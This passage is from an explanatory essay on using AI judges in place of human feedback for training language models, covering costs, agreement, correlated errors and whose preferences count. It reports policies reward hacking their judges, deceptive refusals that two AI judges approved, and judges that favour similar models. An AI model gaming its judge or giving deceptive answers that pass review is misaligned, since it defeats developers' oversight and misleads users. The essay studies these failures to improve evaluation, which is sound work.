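Developers can reserve a judge for evaluation and never train against it. *MEMENTO* (2026), which trains a model to take notes on long documents, did this after frequent reward hacking in early experiments, using Qwen3-14B for training and Qwen3-235B for evaluation. The larger model is harder to fool, but the two may share weaknesses because they come from the same family. *Autorubric* set a better example by checking its results with another company's judge, GPT-5.4-mini. An unrelated judge still isn't guaranteed to catch reward hacking, since GPT-4.1 is unrelated to the Qwen judges and also rewarded the deceptive answers.

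Training against several judges at once should make it harder to exploit any one of them, but the evidence is thin. *EvoLM* (2026) compared one small judge with several ways of combining five judges. The policy trained with the single judge scored 69.3%, against 66.2% to 67.7% for the combinations. However, that judge, Qwen3-1.7B, also graded the final policies, which gave an advantage to the policy trained on its judgments. The result shows that a panel can weaken the training signal, but it can't show whether a panel reduces reward hacking.

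### Updating the rubric, the filter or the judge

Adding criteria as faults appear, as Rezaei and colleagues do with online rubrics, can block a shortcut once someone has noticed it. *MEMENTO* uses a filter for the same purpose. Before the judge grades an answer, rules and a separate model call check it for hedging, ambiguity, special symbols and excessive length. An answer that fails gets no reward, so the policy can't make up the loss elsewhere. The faithfulness experiment suggests that developers should expect to keep making fixes, because the policy found a new shortcut after each one.

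Retraining the judge on the policy's current answers deals with the cause that Gao and colleagues identified, which is that the policy has moved beyond the judge's training data. Their formula gives a rough idea of the benefit. If developers split training into k equal stages and train a new reward model for each, the final quality rises by

gain = β · d · log k

With α = 1 and β = 0.4, a single stage that covers a distance of 8 ends past its peak, at a quality of about 1.3, while four stages of 2 each reach about 5.8. The calculation, which the researchers did not test, assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. It also leaves α unchanged, so new labels do not recover the gain lost to random noise.

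*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) continually updates the judge by training it to distinguish the policy's current answers from reference answers. It pauses the judge's training whenever the judge becomes too good at this, so that the judge doesn't get too far ahead of the policy. The method needs a reference answer for each prompt, and the policy's answers may come to resemble the references without matching their substance.

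Calibrating the judge on a few labels can also help. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used about 100 labels to correct a judge's biases and probabilities, then used the judge to train Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics without reference answers. The model gained 4.65 points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and the gap between the judge's score and the truth stayed stable throughout training. This is good evidence that training against a judge doesn't have to lead to reward hacking. On problems the model mostly failed before training, though, the judge gave the model's answers a 28% chance of being right when only 17% were, and the model improved less than one trained with the answer key.

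For factual questions, developers may not need a judge. Yue and Vance rewarded the model for giving the answer it had given most often when sampled before training. The model earned as much reward as it did when trained with the answer key, and it retained its knowledge of the capitals of former states. The method works only when answers are short enough to match against each other, and it would reinforce any mistake the model makes consistently.

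### Comparing current answers by hand

People found the deceptive refusals by reading the answers, after two AI judges had approved them. Finding a strategy this way doesn't take many human labels when the strategy is common. If it appears in 5% of answers, a random sample of 60 will include at least one example 95% of the time. The sample has to come from the current policy.

Measuring whether training has improved the answers takes more work. *RAR^2* (2026) describes a suitable test for policies trained on rubrics. Experts compared two policies' answers to 200 new health and professional questions, in random order and without knowing which policy wrote which. They judged overall quality instead of applying the rubric, so a policy could not win just by satisfying the criteria it had trained on. As in the earlier audit of 200 comparisons, the margin of error would be about seven points, so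 the test could detect a serious decline but not a small one.

Such comparisons are reliable only when the readers can recognize a bad answer. Anyone can see that a refusal to write a harmless essay is a bad answer, but a faulty proof like those that got past OpenAI's internal review would be much harder to catch.

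## The case for and against replacing human feedback with model judges

One reason to let models do all the judging is that human raters who can't spot a faulty proof can't provide reliable labels for training a judge. Whether developers should do so depends on the task, since some tasks have checkable answers, some need an expert's sense of quality, and some involve values that people dispute.

### What the same money buys

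The cost argument for model judges has three premises: preference training improves with more labels, AI labels cost far less than human labels, and AI labels are nearly as good. If all three hold, developers with a fixed budget will train a better policy by spending it on AI labels than on human ones.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested the third premise at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained reward models on the same pairs of answers, using either the original human labels or labels from PaLM 2 Large. They then used each reward model to train a much smaller PaLM 2 policy, and people compared the policies' answers.

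| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback preferred to the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback preferred to the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 50% | 52% |

Lee and colleagues found that people rated 88% of a model's answers harmless after training on AI feedback, compared with 76% after training on human feedback. They estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. The labelling model was larger than the model being trained, so its labels may have passed on a stronger model's knowledge. But when the researchers used a labeller of the same size for summaries, people still preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time.

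*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) examines pipelines in which a stronger judge mattered much more. Developers commonly had a model imitate answers from GPT-3.5 and then trained it with DPO on GPT-4's preferences. The DPO step could raise win rates by more than ten points. However, imitating GPT-4's answers worked as well or better for every base model, and adding GPT-4's feedback afterwards brought little or no improvement. GPT-4 also judged the final answers, which should have favoured models trained on its preferences. Much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback therefore came from exposure to a better model. Sharma and colleagues did not test human labels, and they caution against applying the result to RLHF, because people find comparing answers easier than writing them.

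The latest comparison, *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), holds spending equal. It put the cost of a human-labelled pair at $1.30. A synthetic pair, written by a small model and judged 32 times by Qwen3-32B, cost one or two cents. For helpfulness, $1,000 therefore bought 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic ones. When used to train three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, synthetic data matched or beat human data at every budget up to $1,000. At $13,000, enough for 10,000 human pairs, human data overtook the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models. It never did so on summaries, where Llama 3.1 8B reached a win rate of 72% with synthetic data and 59% with human data.

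The human data was therefore more useful per pair for improving helpfulness. But the datasets differed in their prompts and answers as well as their labels, so this experiment, unlike Lee and colleagues', doesn't isolate the value of human judgment. The results also depend on scores from an AI judge, gpt-oss-20b, which may have preferred the style of model-written data.

Banerjee and colleagues found that mixing the two sources did no better than using the better one alone. They combined separate datasets, giving each a share of the budget. HyPER's mixtures did better because HyPER selected which pairs within a single dataset needed a human label.

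The training algorithm can also affect which labels produce the better policy. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) labeled a dataset with a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. People then compared a policy trained on those labels with one trained on 50,000 original labels, making 250 comparisons per test. They preferred the policy trained on the classifier's labels when both policies used IPO, a relative of DPO, but preferred the one trained on the original labels when both used DPO.

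### Consistency

AI labels also vary less than human labels. In *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026), repeated runs of the same model agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.92 to 1.00. If noisy labels harm training, more consistent labels should produce a better policy.

The reply is that averaging removes noise but not bias. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) models a human score as the true reward plus a random error that averages zero. For the average of N scores with bias b and standard deviation σ, the expected squared error is

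error = b² + σ²/N

If human scores have no bias and a standard deviation of 1, the average of twelve has an expected squared error of 0.083. If AI scores have a bias of 0.3, their average has an expected squared error of at least 0.09, no matter how many scores developers collect. This comparison assumes that human errors average to zero, but people share biases too.

### Agreement between judges and people

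One argument for model judges is that people often disagree with one another, so developers lose nothing by using a judge that agrees with a rater as often as a second rater would. The best-known evidence for this comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023). GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other, according to the summary in *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026).

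Newer figures are broadly similar. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a Llama judge and human experts classified how chatbots responded to users who disagreed with them.

| Source and task | Judge with a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues, helpful answers | 72% and 76% | 80% |
| Banerjee and colleagues, summaries | 78% and 66% | 60% |
| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, chatbot responses | kappa 0.52 | kappa 0.54 |

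The percentages come from 50 comparisons per task, labelled by two of the researchers, so each could be off by more than ten points.

Even a judge that agrees with people exactly as often as they agree with each other would not be as good as a group of people. Suppose each person picks the better answer 85% of the time and their errors are independent. Two people then agree 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time. A judge that is also right 85% of the time, with errors unrelated to theirs, agrees with each person equally often, so it could replace any one of them. But it could not replace a group of three, because the majority of three people is right 94% of the time, while a judge that repeats its mistakes stays at 85% however many times developers sample it.

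### Whether judging is easier than answering

Lambert points out that people can recognise a better answer before they can write one. If judging takes less skill than answering, as this suggests, a judge can supervise a policy at least as capable as itself. Judging is plainly easier for some tasks, such as factoring a large number, where finding the factors can take months but checking them takes one multiplication.

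The premise is less secure for language models. Sharma and colleagues note that models are often better at writing answers than at judging them, and that reading two long answers can take more compute than writing a new one. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-72B judged answers to hard questions without an answer key. It approved 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers, although the smaller model picked the right option only 41% of the time when the same questions were multiple choice. If the smaller model's written answers were no more accurate than that, at least 30 of every 71 approvals were wrong.

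Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones. But the study used each judge's own answers as the answer key, so a judge could never credit a correct answer that differed from its own. In practice, a judge reads the other model's solution and may recognise that it is right.

Developers can measure how much better a model is at judging answers than at writing them on their own task. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) proposes comparing how well a model answers, recognises a flawed answer, and explains the flaw.

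### Flaws in human feedback

Critics of human feedback say that raters reward flattery and confident errors, so a model trained on their choices learns to please people instead of being right. Banerjee and colleagues cite earlier work by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in which an assertive style swayed annotators. Shi and colleagues warn that as human oversight becomes more difficult, it can reward behaviour that only looks good.

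Some data presented as human preference is barely feedback. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset infers preferences from Reddit scores, which also reflect humour and how many people saw a comment. In experiments by Banerjee and colleagues, training on this dataset left models from all three families below their untrained baseline.

These flaws aren't by themselves a reason to prefer AI judges, which learned from human writing and often from human preferences. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that, for both people and AI, the ratings of two answers conflicted with the direct choice between them in 60% of comparisons. AI judges can also exaggerate human preferences. People slightly preferred the formatted answers, but four of five AI judges chose them almost every time.

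Better working conditions can improve human feedback too. On objective tasks, Liu and colleagues reported an agreement rate of 81% for people working without AI tools, 87% when people guided language models, and 93% when the method also retrieved similar examples. On other tasks, the rates were 76%, 77% and 84%. Unaided people therefore fell further behind on objective tasks than on the others. On objective tasks, language models can use tools to check facts.

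### Moving people upstream

In Constitutional AI, people write the principles and a model applies them. This might help human wishes guide training better, because a committee can spend weeks on a page of principles but only minutes on a label. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes this kind of feedback as a promising way to scale to harder tasks and more data.

People can also supply examples for a model to turn into criteria. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), models wrote sections of academic papers, and a judge compared them with the sections that experts had published. The judge preferred the models' versions 63.5% to 84.6% of the time. The researchers then tuned the grading rubrics on a training set of expert sections. The tuned rubrics also scored the experts higher on new papers. But because the tuning always treated the human section as better, the rubrics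 may partly measure whether a person wrote a section rather than how good it is.

Some evidence suggests that people like what such methods produce. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) trained a policy on reward specifications written by a model. In a small blind test, non-expert raters preferred the trained policy 50.7% of the time and the original policy 8.7% of the time, and the rest were ties.

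But judges still have to interpret written principles, and their values differ. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that the values of ten leading open reward models differed significantly depending on the models they were built from. Developers who choose a judge therefore also choose some of the values that fill the gaps in their principles. A badly worded principle is also a danger, because a consistent judge will apply the mistake everywhere (*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, 2025).

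### What a judge can know about human wishes

Once a judge's training ends, its verdict depends only on its parameters, the text it reads and chance. The verdict therefore can't reveal anything about a person's wishes that the model had not already learned or the prompt does not contain. With H for the person's wish, L for the judge's label, θ for its parameters and x for the text,

I(H; L | θ, x) = 0

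where I is the information that one quantity carries about another. A human label can carry such information because raters can consult their own wishes.

*Why Does RLAIF Work At All?* (Young, 2026) addresses the puzzle of how a model can become more aligned with human values by training on its own judgments. It proposes that pretraining on internet text has already encoded human values in the model's internal representations, and that a constitution brings out the relevant ones. On this view, AI feedback makes the policy act on knowledge of human values it already has, without adding any. One experiment by Lee and colleagues fits this explanation. They used the starting policy as the judge when training it for helpful dialogue, and people preferred the trained policy to the starting one 66% of the time.

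Training on a different model's labels can also give the policy knowledge it lacks. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones that had specialised in each task. Training raised the larger models' accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the labellers' 79.2%. The larger models gained most on tasks where their mistakes differed from the labellers' mistakes.

The argument still holds for preferences that vary from person to person, which can't be inferred from general training text. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) gave a model some of a buyer's choices and asked it to predict the rest. The model was right 61.6% of the time and did better than a coin flip for about four in five buyers.

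### When models make the same mistakes

A judge model's approval of an answer is useful evidence only if the judge would have rejected a wrong one. If a model is right 80% of the time, and the judge approves 90% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, an approved answer is right 95% of the time. If the judge shares the model's blind spots and approves 60% of the wrong answers, that figure drops to 86%, not much better than the 80% without a judge.

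Goel and colleagues measure the overlap with

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. Across nine judges and 39 models, judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In a separate set of 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. Developers may therefore come to rely on AI judges most as the judges' errors become least independent.

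Kim and colleagues found the same trend. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, for people as well as models. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar objection to *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which argues that models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended prompts. *Artificial Hivemind* compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, and it had no human baseline.

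Kohli found that nine model judges provided about 2.2 independent votes, while the human baseline was 5.8 by the same measure. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Shi and colleagues also found that people's errors overlapped less with a model's than two models' errors overlapped with each other.

Changing the type of judge may not prevent confident errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision model. The study could not separate the possible causes, which include similar training, literal reading of the rubric and unstated conventions. If unstated conventions are the cause, rewriting the rubric would help more than adding a judge.

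Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pairing of judge and model against known answers. Developers can then see how far to trust the judge's approval, but they need labels that don't come from another model.

### Rare cases

A judge can agree with people on most comparisons and still fail on the few that matter most. If 100 out of 10,000 comparisons involve dangerous drug combinations, a judge that is right on 30% of those and 92% of the rest has an overall accuracy of 91.4%. Developers who look only at the overall figure would see almost no sign of the problem.

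Replacing the judge with a small number of human labels would leave most of the rare, dangerous comparisons unchecked. If 100 of 10,000 comparisons are dangerous, a random sample of 200 would contain about two of them, whereas the judge reads all 100. Human labelers help more if developers know which rare cases to send them.

### Whose preferences count

For some preferences, a person's choice determines which label is right, so labeling is more than the measurement described so far. A short answer is better for a user because the user likes short answers, and a model can only predict that preference. Developers who replace people's choices with predictions therefore take away those people's say, even if the predictions are accurate.

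A single label can also hide real disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that annotators preferred different answers on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. In samples of these pairs, differences over length played a part in 38% of cases in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in the answers played a part in only 14% and 24%. Pyatkin's *The Limits of Preferences* similarly attributes much of the disagreement to differing viewpoints. Yet standard reward models favoured one answer about as strongly on divided pairs as on agreed ones. AI judges also still picked a winner when people were split, which penalised models for asking the user to clarify an ambiguous request.

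Training can turn a modest majority preference into nearly uniform behavior. If 60% of users prefer a short answer and 40% a long one, a perfectly fitted Bradley-Terry model gives the short answer a reward that is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of the short answer by exp(0.41/β). If the starting odds are even and β is 0.1, the policy writes the short answer 98% of the time. This also happens with human labels, since it comes from averaging users' preferences into one reward. An AI judge that always chooses the short answer makes the problem worse, because the minority's preference never enters the data.

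Developers can try to preserve disagreement between labellers. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer, which made them better at identifying pairs of answers on which people disagree. Ding and colleagues proved that spending a labelling budget to maximise average accuracy can serve one group badly, even when the same budget could have met every group's minimum standard. Giving the groups suitable weights avoids this problem.

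The argument from authority supports asking the people affected rather than hired raters. On the emotional-intelligence test used by Shi and colleagues, crowd workers matched the user's own preference only 46% of the time. Even a user's own answer may not be definitive. A reader commenting on a post by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind points out that people answer differently in different contexts and sometimes reject their own answers on reflection.

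### Facts, expert work and contested values

The case for model judges is strongest for checkable facts. Whether a label is correct doesn't depend on who supplies it, so authority and pluralism hardly matter. A judge with a search engine or a test suite also often has an easier job than the policy. Flaws in human feedback matter most here, because better evidence can show that a rater was wrong. Correlated errors remain a serious objection, but developers can measure them against known answers.

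AI judges save even more money on expert work, but their agreement with human experts is less dependable. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), medical specialists and AI judges compared the same anonymised answers. The judges generally agreed with the specialists about the best system but not about the order of the others. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and even a panel of judges had an average rank correlation with the specialists of −0.067, slightly worse than no correlation.

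AI judges do better when an expert has written a reference answer. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.649 between medical experts and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on exam answers with references. The judge was still more lenient, accepting 270 of 743 answers while the experts accepted 220. This supports shifting experts' work toward writing reference answers and rubrics, each of which can guide many judgments, as long as experts also check how the judge applies them.

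The argument that people should have the authority to decide is strongest on contested values. Consistency can be a drawback there, because a judge that always sides with the majority hides the disagreement. Cheap labels don't help if they reflect the wrong people's views. A model can still apply a rule that people have chosen, but its agreement with the average rater doesn't show that it represents the views of people who disagree.

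A single prompt can involve all three kinds of judgment. Whether ibuprofen raises blood pressure in someone taking lisinopril is a checkable fact. Deciding whether a short answer should include the warning about diuretics takes a pharmacist's expertise. Whether a chatbot should answer at all or send the user to a doctor, as answer D did, is partly a question of values, and Zhang and colleagues found that people often disagree about refusals of this kind.
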